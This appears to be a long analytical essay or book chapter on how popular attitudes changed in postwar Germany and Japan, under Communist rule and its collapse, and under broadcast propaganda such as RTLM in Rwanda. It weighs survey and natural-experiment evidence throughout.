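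West Germans accepted democracy before they felt much attachment to it. For *The Civic Culture* (1963), the political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba surveyed five democracies around 1959. West Germans were well informed and usually voted, but only 7% named their political institutions as something they were proud of, compared with 46% of the British and 85% of Americans. The political scientist David Conradt found that the share had risen to 31% in a 1978 German survey that asked the same question.

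West Germans' attitudes to Jews clearly changed less in the 1950s than their opinions on political parties. Surveys in the early 1950s classed about a third of West Germans as antisemitic, and Voigtländer and Voth cite later studies that found similar proportions into the 1970s. In December 1951 only 5% of respondents said they felt guilty towards Jews, and 21% thought that Jews were partly responsible for what had happened to them under the Nazis. A 1989 survey found that 14% held extreme or significant negative views of Jews. These studies defined antisemitism differently, so they cannot give an exact rate of decline.

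### Defeat, prosperity and new generations

The arrival of new generations cannot explain the early change. Support for having several parties rose by 23 points in six years, or about 3.8 points a year, more than twice the maximum that cohort replacement could add. The people who came of age in the early 1950s had also spent much of their childhood in Nazi schools. Many older adults must therefore have changed their answers, although some of them had no opinion in 1950. Replacement probably mattered more from the 1960s, when people who had gone to school in the Federal Republic became voters.

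Total defeat removed the old regime as a practical alternative. After the First World War, nationalists could claim that traitors at home had betrayed an undefeated army. In 1945 foreign troops occupied the whole country, and few Germans could believe such a story. Boynton and Loewenberg's *The Decay of Support for Monarchy and the Hitler Regime* starts from the idea that support for a government depends partly on how people see the alternatives. By the 1950s the other obvious alternative was communist East Germany, which most West Germans disliked. Yet the 1947 surveys show that defeat alone did not convince people that Nazi ideas had been wrong.

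West Germany then prospered, and unemployment fell from about 11% in 1950 to about 1% in 1960. *On the Road to Weimar* (Cusack, 1997) finds that Germans' satisfaction with their political system depended substantially on how well the economy and the government performed. After reunification in 1990, satisfaction in western Germany fell to the lowest level yet recorded.

However, being satisfied with how a democracy is working is different from believing in democracy. During the recession of 1966 and 1967, the far-right National Democratic Party won seats in several state parliaments, but in the federal election of 1969 it got only 4.3% of the vote and no seats. Support for having several parties continued to rise through the economic troubles of the 1970s. Economic growth may have given people time to get used to democracy, and by the 1970s most people's support for it no longer depended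 on growth.

Historians and political scientists also disagree about how much credit the Allies deserve. Strote's *Lions and Lambs* gives more credit to Germans from rival political and religious camps, who had fought one another before 1933 but were united afterwards by their opposition to Hitler. *Regime Change*, which compares Germany with Iraq, attributes popular support for the new state to strong institutions combined with moral ambiguity about the Nazi past. On this account, West Germany won over former Nazis partly by not looking closely at what they had done. That helped stabilise the country but left many Nazi-era judges in office.

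The public reckoning came later. Israel tried Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews, in 1961, and a court in Frankfurt tried former guards and officials from Auschwitz between 1963 and 1965. In 1968, students demanded that their parents' generation explain itself. Most West Germans already supported democracy by then, so these events could not have caused the original change. They better explain West Germans' later willingness to discuss German guilt.

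These influences all affected the whole country at once, so national surveys cannot separate their effects. According to Eurozine's *Forced democratization*, George W. Bush nevertheless repeatedly cited the re-education of Germany to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq then went through years of insurgency and civil war. Estimating the chances of such a project from West Germany and Japan alone means selecting only cases that succeeded.

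### Comparing the zones

Researchers can use the occupation zones to isolate the effect of denazification. The Allies drew the zone borders for military and diplomatic reasons, without regard to local opinion, so Germans with similar views could end up under different policies.

Voigtländer and Voth compared the zones using the same 1996 and 2006 surveys of attitudes to Jews that they used to study Nazi schooling. Committed antisemites made up 7.6% of respondents in the former French zone, 6.7% in the American zone, 3.9% in the British zone and 3.0% in the Soviet zone. Average opinion followed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 7, people in the British zone scored about 0.35 points (roughly 0.3 SD) lower than people in the American zone, after adjustment for age, education, city size and the local share of foreigners. Scores in the Soviet zone were lower than in the American zone by about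 the same amount, while the French and American zones did not differ clearly.

Voigtländer and Voth argue that broad punishment caused resentment. The Americans investigated a large part of the population and quickly punished many minor offenders, while important Nazis often escaped. The British concentrated on powerful officials and dismissed fewer people. The Soviets removed tainted senior officials, especially judges, but let ordinary party members make a new start if they joined the Communists. They argue that this allowed ordinary Germans to distance themselves from Nazi ideas without feeling accused.

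The evidence for this has several weaknesses. East Germans lived under communist rule for four decades after the Soviet occupation began, which could easily have affected their views of Jews or their willingness to express them. The sample included few cities in the French zone. Places in the British zone had also voted somewhat less for antisemitic parties before the Nazis came to power. When Voigtländer and Voth controlled for votes between 1890 and 1912, which they could do only for a smaller sample, the gap in average opinion between the British and American zones shrank to 0.24 points, and the gap in committed antisemitism was no longer statistically significant.

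They also compared places within 100 kilometres of the border between the British and American zones, where other regional differences should be smaller. The British side was less antisemitic in most of these tests, but the gap in average opinion was not significant when they controlled for the votes before 1914.

A more basic difficulty is that there were only four zones. Although thousands of people answered the questions, any other difference between northern and southern Germany could produce the same result. Differences within the American zone were also larger than those between zones. Of all the districts surveyed, Lower Bavaria had the highest average antisemitism and Middle Franconia the lowest, though both were in American-occupied Bavaria. Committed antisemites made up 16.4% of respondents in Lower Bavaria and 1.9% in Middle Franconia. Small local samples exaggerate such contrasts,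 but occupation policy cannot explain a gap between two districts with the same occupier.

Surveys taken much closer to the events suggest that harsh punishment damaged support for democracy more than broad punishment did. Capoccia and Pop-Eleches compared opposition to a one-party state in polls from 1953, 1955 and 1957 with the results of denazification in each region. Support for democracy was lower where tribunals had convicted more people as offenders, and higher where they had convicted more as fellow travellers, with light penalties. In 1957 the relationship was strongest among frequent newspaper readers, radio listeners and people with busy social lives, who were the most likely to know what the tribunals had done. This makes coincidence less likely, though the comparison covers only a few regions.

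In their later study of the defendants themselves, Capoccia and Pop-Eleches found that being tried did not by itself reduce support for democracy in 1957. Support was lower among defendants who had faced less fair procedures and lived where fewer others had been punished, which could have made them feel singled out.

These results fit Voigtländer and Voth's account of the American zone, where penalties were harsher, but not their account of the French zone. The French punished a larger share of people than the Americans or the British did, but mostly with mild sanctions, and they rejected the idea of collective guilt. If broad, mild punishment was good for democratic attitudes, resentment of it is unlikely to explain the high antisemitism in the French zone fifty years later. However, support for democracy and antisemitism are different attitudes and may have responded differently.

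### Refugees and local memory

More than ten million Germans fled or were expelled from eastern Europe. The authorities sent them to places with undamaged housing, so the number of newcomers in a town had little to do with its politics. In the cities sampled in *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, expellees made up between 5% and 35% of the population in 1956, with a median of 17%. The paper finds that in cities above the median, votes for antisemitic parties before 1914 and for the Nazis generally predicted attitudes in 1996 and 2006 less well than in the others.

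Refugees interrupted the process by which families and neighbours passed on local views, but they did not necessarily make a town less antisemitic, since many came from regions that had voted heavily for the Nazis. Other findings in the study also suggest that attitudes spread through personal ties. Old voting patterns better predicted attitudes to Jews among people who said their family and friends agreed with one another about foreigners. Immigrants' views of foreigners had little connection with those of local Germans, but their children's views were much closer to those of the locals.

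If this is right, mass migration changed whom people talked to, which licensed newspapers and compulsory films could not easily do. But the study compares towns, so it does not measure how much the arrival of refugees changed West Germany as a whole.

### Japan under occupation

The occupation of Japan lasted from September 1945 to April 1952. The American general Douglas MacArthur led it as Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers. He governed through the existing Japanese ministries and kept Emperor Hirohito on the throne, since the emperor could order officials and soldiers to cooperate. The occupiers barred about 200,000 people from public life, most of them former military officers, but far fewer ordinary people went before a tribunal than in Germany.

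Before the war, Japanese schools taught children that the emperor descended from the sun goddess and that dying for him was an honour. On 1 January 1946 Hirohito publicly rejected the "false conception" that the emperor was divine. MacArthur's staff drafted a new constitution in about a week that February. It made the emperor a symbol of the state without political power, renounced war and gave women equal rights. Parliament adopted it with some changes, and it took effect in May 1947.

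Many Japanese seem to have welcomed these changes quickly. In a poll by the newspaper *Mainichi* in May 1946, 85% approved of the emperor's new role and 70% thought the renunciation of war was necessary. But the paper had questioned mainly educated people, who had heard little open criticism of the draft constitution. American censors barred the press from reporting that foreigners had written it.

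The American-led occupation authorities abolished Japan's wartime controls on speech and then imposed their own. They banned criticism of MacArthur's headquarters and the Allies, and suppressed much of what survivors wrote about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The historian John Dower writes in *Embracing Defeat* (1999) that newspapers could not even mention the censorship. Many Japanese journalists learned to avoid difficult subjects while the Americans were teaching free speech.

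At the end of 1945, the occupiers suspended school lessons in morals, Japanese history and geography. Pupils inked out militarist passages in their old textbooks. A 1947 law made individual dignity and peace aims of education, and a new system gave boys and girls nine years of compulsory schooling. Many of the teachers now teaching democracy had taught devotion to the emperor two years earlier.

Japan's land reform relied on material incentives rather than lessons. The government bought land from landlords and sold it cheaply to the tenants who farmed it. Inflation soon made the payments to landlords almost worthless. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46% to 10%. Millions of families, including any who were unconvinced by the new textbooks, now had property to lose if the old order returned.

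Japanese governments reversed some of the reforms after 1952. Politicians whom the Americans had purged returned to office, and one of them, Nobusuke Kishi, a wartime minister, became prime minister in 1957. Appointed school boards replaced elected ones in 1956, and schools began teaching morals again in 1958. But no government tried to take away women's right to vote or return the land to its former owners. Conservative leaders wanted to revise the constitution, but seventy years after it took effect they had not amended it. This is only partial evidence of what the public wanted, since an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of parliament as well as a majority in a referendum.

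### Family, politics and loyalty in Japanese surveys

Japan's Institute of Statistical Mathematics has surveyed adults about every five years since 1953 for its study of the Japanese national character. The surveys began after the occupation had ended, so they cannot measure changes in the first eight years after the war, but they do show what happened once Japan governed itself again.

Attitudes to the family changed quickly. In 1953, 73% of respondents said that a couple without children should adopt a child to continue the family line, even if the child was not a blood relative. By 1968, 43% agreed. This fall of 2 points a year was too fast for cohort replacement alone to explain. In 1958, 27% of women said they would want to be a woman if they were born again. The figure rose to 48% in 1968 and 71% in 2013.

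The occupation probably helped weaken the old family system. A new civil code had abolished the legal authority of the head of the household and the eldest son's right to inherit everything. But in the same period, millions of people left farming for jobs in the cities, where a family line mattered less. The surveys cannot separate the effect of the law from that of economic growth, which would probably have weakened the old system even without an occupation.

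Views of political authority also changed, though less steadily. In 1953, 43% of the study's respondents agreed that people should leave the country's affairs to a good political leader instead of discussing them among themselves. Agreement fell to 23% in 1973, but was back above 30% five years later.

Attitudes to personal loyalty at work hardly changed. Respondents chose between a boss who never asked for extra work but took no interest in employees' private lives, and one who sometimes demanded more than the rules allowed but looked after people personally. In 1953, 85% preferred the second boss, and in 1973, 81% did. The occupiers had no programme to change what people wanted from an employer, so this was not a failure of re-education. It shows that people could adopt new views on elections, inheritance and the position of women while keeping older ideas about obligation.

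Attachment to the emperor weakened without turning into hostility. Before the constitution changed, polls found that about nine in ten Japanese wanted to keep the throne. In a 1973 survey by the public broadcaster NHK, a third of respondents expressed respect for the emperor and a fifth had warm feelings towards him, while 43% felt nothing in particular and only 2% felt antipathy.

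## Communist rule and its end: what was believed, what was hidden and what remained

By the early 1950s Communist parties governed about a third of the world's people. They controlled the press, the schools and most jobs, and in the Soviet Union this lasted seven decades, far longer than the Nazis ruled Germany. Between 1989 and 1991 the Communist governments of Europe collapsed, and pollsters could finally ask people there what they thought. The Chinese Communist Party still rules, so researchers in China have had to study its influence while people are still under pressure from it.

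### Thought reform in China

After taking power in 1949, the Chinese Communists tried to change what people believed as well as what they did. The American psychiatrist Lifton (1961) describes two elements of this "thought reform" in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*. In confession, people exposed and renounced the wrongs of their past, and in re-education they learned to see the world as Communists did. He had interviewed 25 Westerners released from Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese who had left the mainland.

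Most Chinese people experienced thought reform in a study group. The psychologist Schein (1960), in *Brainwashing*, reports that the Communist Party organised groups of 10 to 12 in every village, school, factory and jail. Members could raise doubts about the official view, but the others then had to defend that view until everyone agreed. Each member wrote a detailed autobiography, which the group searched for "reactionary" tendencies. Group leaders mixed politics with ordinary morality, so being unselfish came to include paying higher taxes willingly.

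Intellectuals faced a campaign of their own from late 1951. The education ministry called together 3,000 professors and administrators from the Peking and Tientsin area, and the premier, Zhou Enlai, spoke to them for five hours. Similar meetings followed across the country. Famous scholars denounced their own careers, sometimes in front of their students, and newspapers printed the confessions.

Thought reform was most intense in prison. A Western prisoner could not send or receive letters and shared a cell with Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform. These cellmates demanded a sincere confession day and night, and if he was in manacles, he needed their help even to eat. Schein calls this stage "unfreezing". In the next stage, "changing", the prisoner began to see that his cellmates were sincere, became attached to one or more of them, and judged his own past by their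 standards. An innocent earlier letter home about a trip through farmland now looked to him like economic intelligence for the enemy.

This resembles what Kelman called identification, in which people hold a view for the sake of a relationship. Schein thought a change would last only if it fitted the prisoner's other values and people at home supported it. That seldom happened. By his estimate, no more than about 50 Westerners went through the full process, and few of them still defended Communism after their release. Lifton counted one true convert among his 25 Western subjects. Three or four years after leaving prison, most of the others were harsher towards Communism than they had been before their arrest. But many still felt fear and guilt, and many also said the ordeal had made them more confident and more sensitive to other people.

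We can learn little from these results about the Chinese who stayed. The Westerners went home to friends who thought the confessions absurd, and Lifton's Chinese subjects were refugees, so thought reform had failed on them. Better evidence came in the spring of 1957, when Mao Zedong invited public criticism of the party under the slogan "Let a hundred flowers bloom". Within weeks students and professors were attacking the party's monopoly of power. Mao ended the campaign, and the party branded more than half a million people as "rightists". Schein took the criticism as a sign that thought reform had not changed people deeply, although he believed its idealism had strongly impressed many of the young. The punishments also taught people to be more careful about giving their opinions when asked.

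### The fear of brainwashing

The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" in 1950 to translate a colloquial Chinese expression. During the Korean War, captured American airmen confessed to germ warfare and other prisoners signed peace petitions, and many Americans concluded that the Chinese had found a way to control minds. The army gave returning prisoners a long series of interviews and psychological tests because it worried that the Chinese had swayed them, according to Schein's 1961 book *Coercive Persuasion*.

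The captors had converted almost nobody. According to the history website Korean War Educator, 7,140 Americans became prisoners, 4,418 returned and 21 refused to go home, or about one in 200 of the survivors. One Briton and 325 South Koreans also stayed, according to Anzac Portal's *Other prisoners*. Picturing Black History's *Black Soldiers After the Korean War* reports that all but two of the 21 Americans had gone home by the 1960s.

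Collaboration was much more common than conversion. Estimates of the share of American prisoners who collaborated at least once ranged from 10% to 70%, depending on what counted. Prisoners had strong reasons to cooperate, since about 2,700 of the Americans died and the Chinese gave more food and medicine to those who helped them. The Chinese also separated officers from their men, planted informers and held back letters from home, so prisoners stopped trusting one another. The lectures were crude. One lecturer told the Americans that very few people in their country owned a car.

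At WNYC's *Symposium on Communist Brainwashing*, the sociologist Albert Biderman said that prisoners had complied more because of their situation than their character, and that none had complied or resisted completely. Schein concluded that the Chinese methods were not new and could be resisted.

Many more prisoners on the other side refused to return. Chang reports in *The Hijacked War* that about two-thirds of some 21,000 Chinese prisoners went to Taiwan, ruled by the Communists' Nationalist enemies, rather than back to Communist China. The Nationalists presented this as proof that the Chinese people rejected Communism. But many of these men had served in the Nationalist army before the Communists absorbed their units, and in some camps anti-Communist prisoners beat or forcibly tattooed men who wanted to go home. Their choices therefore reflected who controlled their compound as well as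 what they believed.

### A model of hidden opinion

When a government punishes dissent, its opponents, foreign observers and even its own leaders find it hard to know what people really think. The economist Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a model of preference falsification to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. Each person has a private preference x, between 0 (keep the present order) and 1 (adopt the opposition's programme), and expresses a public preference y. The satisfaction a person gets from expressing y is

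V(y) = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|).

R is the social reward for taking that position, which grows as more people take it. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which falls as a person's public position moves away from their private one. People ignore their own effect on the outcome, because one person among millions has almost none. In the simplest version, everyone publicly supports either the government (y = 0) or the opposition (y = 1).

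Suppose that the reward for joining a side equals the share of people expected on that side, and that the honesty term is simply 1 − |x − y|. If S is the expected share of the opposition, a person joins it when

S + x > (1 − S) + (1 − x), or x > 1 − S.

The table applies this rule to an invented country.

| Opposition that people expect | Private preference needed to join | Opposition that appears |
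|---|---|---|
| 0% | above 1 | 0% |
| 10% | above 0.9 | 5% |
| 20% | above 0.8 | 20% |
| 30% | above 0.7 | 45% |
| 45% | above 0.55 | 70% |
| 70% | above 0.3 | 95% |
| 95% | above 0.05 | 100% |

In this country 70% of people privately lean towards the opposition, with preferences above 0.55. Yet if they all expect others to stay silent, they stay silent too, and the government appears to have unanimous support. If an incident makes people expect 10% to protest, only 5% do, and the next crowd is smaller still. If they expect 30%, then 45% protest, which leads 70% to join and soon almost everyone. The process resembles Granovetter's thresholds, but Kuran adds that people differ because those who dislike the government most find it most painful to pretend.

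The model also implies that people can grow steadily angrier without revolting, or even showing their anger, as long as each expects the others to keep quiet. Kuran cites a study of France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between hardship and collective violence.

Revolutions have surprised well-informed people. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. As late as December 1978, aides to his main opponent, Ayatollah Khomeini, were looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa expired the following April. Kuran also notes that Lenin, speaking in Switzerland a few weeks before the Tsar fell in 1917, expected men of his age to die before revolution came to Russia.

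*Now out of Never* (1991), also by Kuran, applies the model to eastern Europe. In May 1989 East German officials announced that nearly 99% of voters had supported the official candidates in local elections. They had falsified the count, but most people had gone along with the ritual. The country had seen no mass demonstrations since 1953, when the authorities violently suppressed a revolt (Lohmann 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*). People marched in Leipzig on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September 1989. A few thousand came to the first march and about 70,000 on 9 October, when the security forces did not shoot. More than 300,000 marched on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall opened three days later. In a free election in March 1990, the renamed Communist party won 16% of the vote.

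Early that year the Allensbach institute asked East Germans whether they had expected, a year before, that such a revolution would happen. About three-quarters said it had completely surprised them, and only 5% said they had expected it.

### Explaining revolutions after the fact

Kuran's model can seem to fit any outcome. If a government survives, its people were either content or afraid, and if it falls, they must have been hiding their opposition. Researchers usually learn about private preferences only after a regime falls, when former supporters have a reason to say they were always against it. *Now out of Never* does predict that revolutions will keep surprising the world, but only a reliable method of forecasting them could prove it wrong. The sociologist Randall Collins, who had argued around 1980 that military overstretch would break up the Soviet empire, thought such forecasts were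 possible. However, his theory concerned decades and could not have identified 1989 as the year.

Kurzman (2004), a sociologist who studied the Iranian revolution, describes explanation in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation* as a form of "retroactive prediction". But in Kurzman's account, Iranians in 1978 were confused and acted on guesses about one another that could change quickly and unpredictably. If so, many of them may not have had a settled breaking point that even a better survey could have discovered beforehand.

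A small example by Lohmann shows that even complete knowledge of private opinion might not be enough to predict a revolt. Ten people would all gain equally from a change of regime, and a revolt succeeds if at least three take part. Each person knows only how much they themselves would lose by joining, which is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to the full value of success. Three patterns of behaviour are then self-consistent: nobody joins, each person joins with a probability of 3.6%, or each joins with a probability of 28%. The revolt's chance of success is zero in the first case, about 0.5% in the second and 57% in the third, even though the people and their grievances are the same and only their expectations of one another differ.

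Lohmann also criticises the evidence from Leipzig. In a survey of 1,300 residents in late 1990, many said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. By then they knew the protests had succeeded, and they might have remembered their thoughts differently if the army had crushed the protests.

Thirty years after Kuran's first paper on the subject, *The Logic of Revolutions* (Kuran and Romero 2019) still held that revolutions are usually unforeseeable, because outsiders cannot observe what leads individuals to protest. Researchers can now estimate part of this, the opposition that people hide, with list experiments. Half the sample says how many items on a short list they agree with, without saying which. The other half does the same for a list with one sensitive item added. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with that item. In early 2015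 Timothy Frye and colleagues used this method in Russia and estimated that about 80% of people supported Vladimir Putin, not far below the figure from direct questions. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found much more concealment in China, where direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points. These estimates are imprecise, and they cannot show when people will stop hiding their views. But researchers can use them to test claims about hidden opposition before a revolution happens.

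### Western television and uncensored news

Most East Germans could watch West German television, so their government never fully controlled the information they received. In 2009, Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller tested whether the broadcasts had turned viewers against the government. They used surveys of young people that an official institute in Leipzig had carried out in 1988 and 1989 and the government had kept secret. Most people around Dresden could not receive the western channels because they lived in a valley far from the transmitters. Kern and Hainmueller used this difference in access to estimate the effect of watching.

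They found that western television made viewers more satisfied with life in East Germany and more favourable to the regime. Viewers watched mainly for entertainment, which probably made a dull and restricted life easier to bear. Applications to leave the country, which people made at some risk, were also more common where western television was unavailable. Most of the comparison rests on a single region, Dresden, so anything else unusual about it could affect the result. A later study by Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Kern found no sign that western television made protests more likely in 1989.

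Yuyu Chen and David Yang ran a more direct test in China, published in 2019. China's censors block many foreign websites, but special software can get around the blocks. Starting in late 2015, Chen and Yang followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave a randomly chosen group free access to this software. Nearly half of that group never used it. Those who did spent almost no time on foreign news, and free access alone had no clear effect on what students knew or thought about politics.

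For four months, some students also received newsletters about the Chinese-language edition of the *New York Times* and small rewards for answering quiz questions about its articles. These students began to read foreign news, and many continued after the rewards stopped. They learned about events that the censors had hidden, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about China's economy. Some paid to keep the software. They had therefore lacked interest earlier because they did not know what they were missing or did not expect it to be worth the trouble, not because of a fixed preference.

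The students passed on only a little of what they learned to their roommates. Chen and Yang calculated that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more people had access to the open internet, because demand for uncensored information was so low and so little of it spread by word of mouth. The experiment does not separate the effect of uncensored facts from that of one newspaper's critical view of China, and students at leading universities are an unusual group. Demand can rise suddenly. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that when China blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users got round the block to keep their accounts and then began to visit other forbidden sites.

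### New textbooks in Chinese schools

After the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, said the party's biggest mistake of the previous decade had been in education. The government later rewrote the school curriculum, and provinces introduced new high-school politics textbooks at different times between 2004 and 2010. The new books presented China's political system as a form of democracy and included more about the faults of free markets.

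In 2017 Davide Cantoni, Yuyu Chen, David Yang and two colleagues published a study of whether the new textbooks worked, based on a survey of about 2,000 students at Peking University. In each province, they compared the first year of pupils to use the new textbooks with the year before. These two groups could also differ because of other changes from year to year, so the researchers compared the gap between them with the gap between pupils of the same ages in provinces where the textbooks had not changed between those years.

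Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The differences were a fraction of a standard deviation, and the results for behaviour were mixed. The government also wanted to change views on the environment and ethnic minorities, but had little success.

This is stronger evidence on schooling than the comparison of German birth cohorts, because pupils only a year apart shared almost everything except their textbooks. However, it concerns only one change of curriculum, not a whole political education. These students had learned the books thoroughly for a very competitive entrance examination, and some may have given the answers they thought were expected in a Chinese survey. Statisticians have since shown that such comparisons can mislead when a reform's effects grow over time or differ from place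 to place. The students answered within a few years of leaving school, while the same government was still in power, so nobody knows whether the effect would survive a change of regime.

### Religion after Soviet atheism

The Soviet campaign against religion can be studied over a longer period. The Bolsheviks took church property after 1917, banned religious teaching in schools and sponsored the League of the Militant Godless, which claimed more than five million members. By the late 1930s only a few hundred of the tens of thousands of Orthodox churches were still open.

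The Soviet census of January 1937 asked everyone aged 16 or over about their religion. About 55 million people, or 56%, said they were believers. They told this to an official who came to their home and wrote down their names, in a year when the secret police would shoot tens of thousands of clergy. Fear probably lowered the figure, although some believers may have hoped that a high count would get their church reopened. Stalin suppressed the census, mainly because it counted millions fewer people than he had announced, and no later Soviet census asked about religion.

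The campaign had some effect over the next half-century. The Pew Research Center has compared surveys conducted in Russia since 1991, the year the Soviet Union broke up.

| Russian adults | 1991 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Call themselves Orthodox Christians | 31% | 72% |
| Have no religion | 61% | 18% |
| Express some belief in God | 38% | 56% |
| Attend services at least once a month | 2% | 7% |

The share of Russians calling themselves Orthodox rose by 2.4 points a year. Cohort replacement could not have produced so fast a rise even if the generations had disagreed completely, so many adults must have changed what they called themselves. Some had surely hidden their faith before, but this cannot explain the whole rise. In 2008 more people called themselves Orthodox than said they believed in God, so at least 16% of adults called themselves Orthodox without professing that belief. For many,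 being Orthodox had become part of being Russian. Regular churchgoing did not return with this identity, and few parents who had grown up without churchgoing could teach it to their children.

Unbelief lasted longer in East Germany. About nine in ten East Germans belonged to a church in 1950, and about three in ten did by 1990. The government shot far fewer clergy than Stalin did. It relied more on a secular coming-of-age ceremony, which had replaced confirmation for most teenagers by around 1960, and on people knowing that active Christians might be refused a university place. Religion did not revive after 1990, and most children of nonreligious parents are not religious either. Eastern Germany was mostly Protestant and had been less churchgoing than the west even before the war, so the government was pushing people in a direction many were already moving. In Poland, where the Catholic Church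 stood for national independence, Communist rule did much less damage to religion.

### What East Germans kept

The division of Germany seemed to offer an ideal natural experiment on Communism, since one people had lived for four decades under two systems. "Good-bye Lenin (or Not?)", a 2007 study by Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, used a long-running German panel survey that had asked people in 1997 and 2002 whether the state or individuals should provide for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families, and people who need care. East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans with similar incomes and jobs did, and the gap was widest among older people, who in the East had lived longest under Communism.

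The gap narrowed from the first survey to the second. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would disappear in 20 to 40 years if it kept closing at that rate. They attributed about two-thirds of the narrowing to people changing their minds and one-third to younger generations replacing older ones. The forecast is extrapolated from only two surveys, five years apart, so the exact number of years means little. But the sociologist Stefan Svallfors also found convergence in a different set of surveys, taken between 1990 and 2006.

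In 2020, Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann questioned the whole comparison between East and West Germany. Before the Second World War, what became East Germany already had more industrial workers and fewer churchgoers than what became West Germany, and more of its women had jobs. The war and the occupying armies then affected the two sides differently. About a fifth of East Germany's population also fled to the west before the Wall went up in 1961. If those who most disliked state control were the most likely to leave, their departure would have made the remaining population more favourable to the state even if Communism had changed nobody's mind.

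This makes the size of the effect uncertain, but the effect is probably real. Differences dating back to the 1920s would not easily explain why the gap was wider among people who had lived longer under Communism, or why it began to close after 1990. In *Communism's Shadow* (2017), Grigore Pop-Eleches and Joshua Tucker found a similar pattern across the former Communist countries. People who had lived longer under Communism supported democracy and markets less and state welfare more. Years lived under it in adulthood mattered at least as much as years in childhood, which is hard to reconcile with the impressionable-years hypothesis.

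Other differences have not narrowed. East Germans were more accepting than West Germans of mothers of young children having jobs, and Stefan Bauernschuster and Helmut Rainer found that this gap did not shrink in the two decades after reunification. Eastern Germany kept many of its nurseries, and daughters there had grown up with working mothers, so the attitude still suited the way people lived.

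In the German General Social Survey, about 70% of East Germans agreed in 1991 that socialism was a good idea badly carried out. About the same share agreed in 2018, some 30 points more than in the west. The wording is almost the same as in the American surveys about National Socialism after 1945, and just as ambiguous. Most of the East Germans who agreed did not want the old state back. In 2020 nearly 90% of East Germans considered democracy the best form of government, and by 2018 a person's view of socialism no longer predicted how satisfied they were with German democracy.

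Loyalty to the Communist state disappeared within months, at least in public. Support for state welfare faded over decades and remained strongest among people who had spent much of their adult lives under the old system. Religious unbelief and acceptance of working mothers were the changes most likely to reach a generation that had never known Communism, because children could learn them at home.

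## Radio and television since the 1980s: natural experiments on attitudes and behaviour

Most broadcasters since the 1980s have had more competition than German radio had under the Nazis. New stations and cable channels reached some places years before others, and hills blocked signals from reaching some places at all. Researchers have used these differences to look for effects on killing, births, family life and voting. They have also tested a few programmes in randomised experiments.

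### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, Rwanda's Hutu-led government, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Most Rwandans got their news only from the radio. The most popular station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), belonged to Hutu extremists. It called Tutsis cockroaches, demanded their extermination and made clear that the government would not punish anyone for killing them.

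Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence RTLM caused. The station had one transmitter on a mountain in the northwest and another in the capital, Kigali, and radio engineers' software can predict where their signals were audible. The owners may have chosen sites near likely supporters, so a simple comparison of villages with good and bad reception would be misleading. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore compared villages within the same commune, a district of about ten villages, and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill happened to block the signal, and were unrelated to the village characteristics in the data, such as population density and distance to a main road.

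Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised violence, mainly by militias, and 433,000 for other violence. A village with full reception had 62 to 69% more prosecutions than one with none. Few villages had full reception, so the effect on the whole country was smaller. He attributes the participation of about 51,000 of those prosecuted, or 10%, to RTLM. The share was 29% for militia violence and 6.5% for other violence.

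Most of the effect on militias came from neighbouring villages. More people joined militias where a larger share of the population within 10 kilometres could hear the station, even if their own village could not. Reception further away made no difference. The size of this spillover is very uncertain. The central estimate implies that militia participation would be nearly eight times as high with all the neighbours able to listen as with none, but the 95% confidence interval goes down to 1.7 times.

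Two checks support the main result. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the less extreme state station, had no clear effect on prosecutions. In a household survey from 1999 and 2000, mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more children, especially sons, which fits the killers' tendency to target males.

The political scientist Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, had earlier argued that radio's effects were only "marginal and conditional". The genocide extended across the country, beyond the reach of RTLM's signal. Straus compared four possible maps of the signal's range with the places where violence began earliest, and none clearly matched. Most of the killing was over by early May, but the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts date from later that month. Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators. About 15% of those who answered a question about radio said it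 had led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said officials or groups of violent men had recruited them face to face.

This is good evidence against the popular idea that RTLM drove the whole genocide, but it is compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, which attributes 90% of participation to other causes. Face-to-face recruitment could also explain how the station affected villages that could not receive it. The timing is harder to reconcile with a strong effect, although only four of the 34 transcripts Straus studied are known to come from the first month. Straus kept the same conclusion in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

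Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, argues that radio reception at home may be a poor measure of who got the message. Rwandans listened in bars, at work and in other people's houses, and repeated what they had heard. They may also have carried radios to the fields, as people did in Zambia and Kenya. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, also found that adding radio reception to Yanagizawa-Drott's model did not improve its predictions of which villages had more prosecutions. These objections cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence. A poor measure of listening would usually make a real effect look smaller, and a cause that explains 10% of participation may add little to predictions when villages differ in many other ways.

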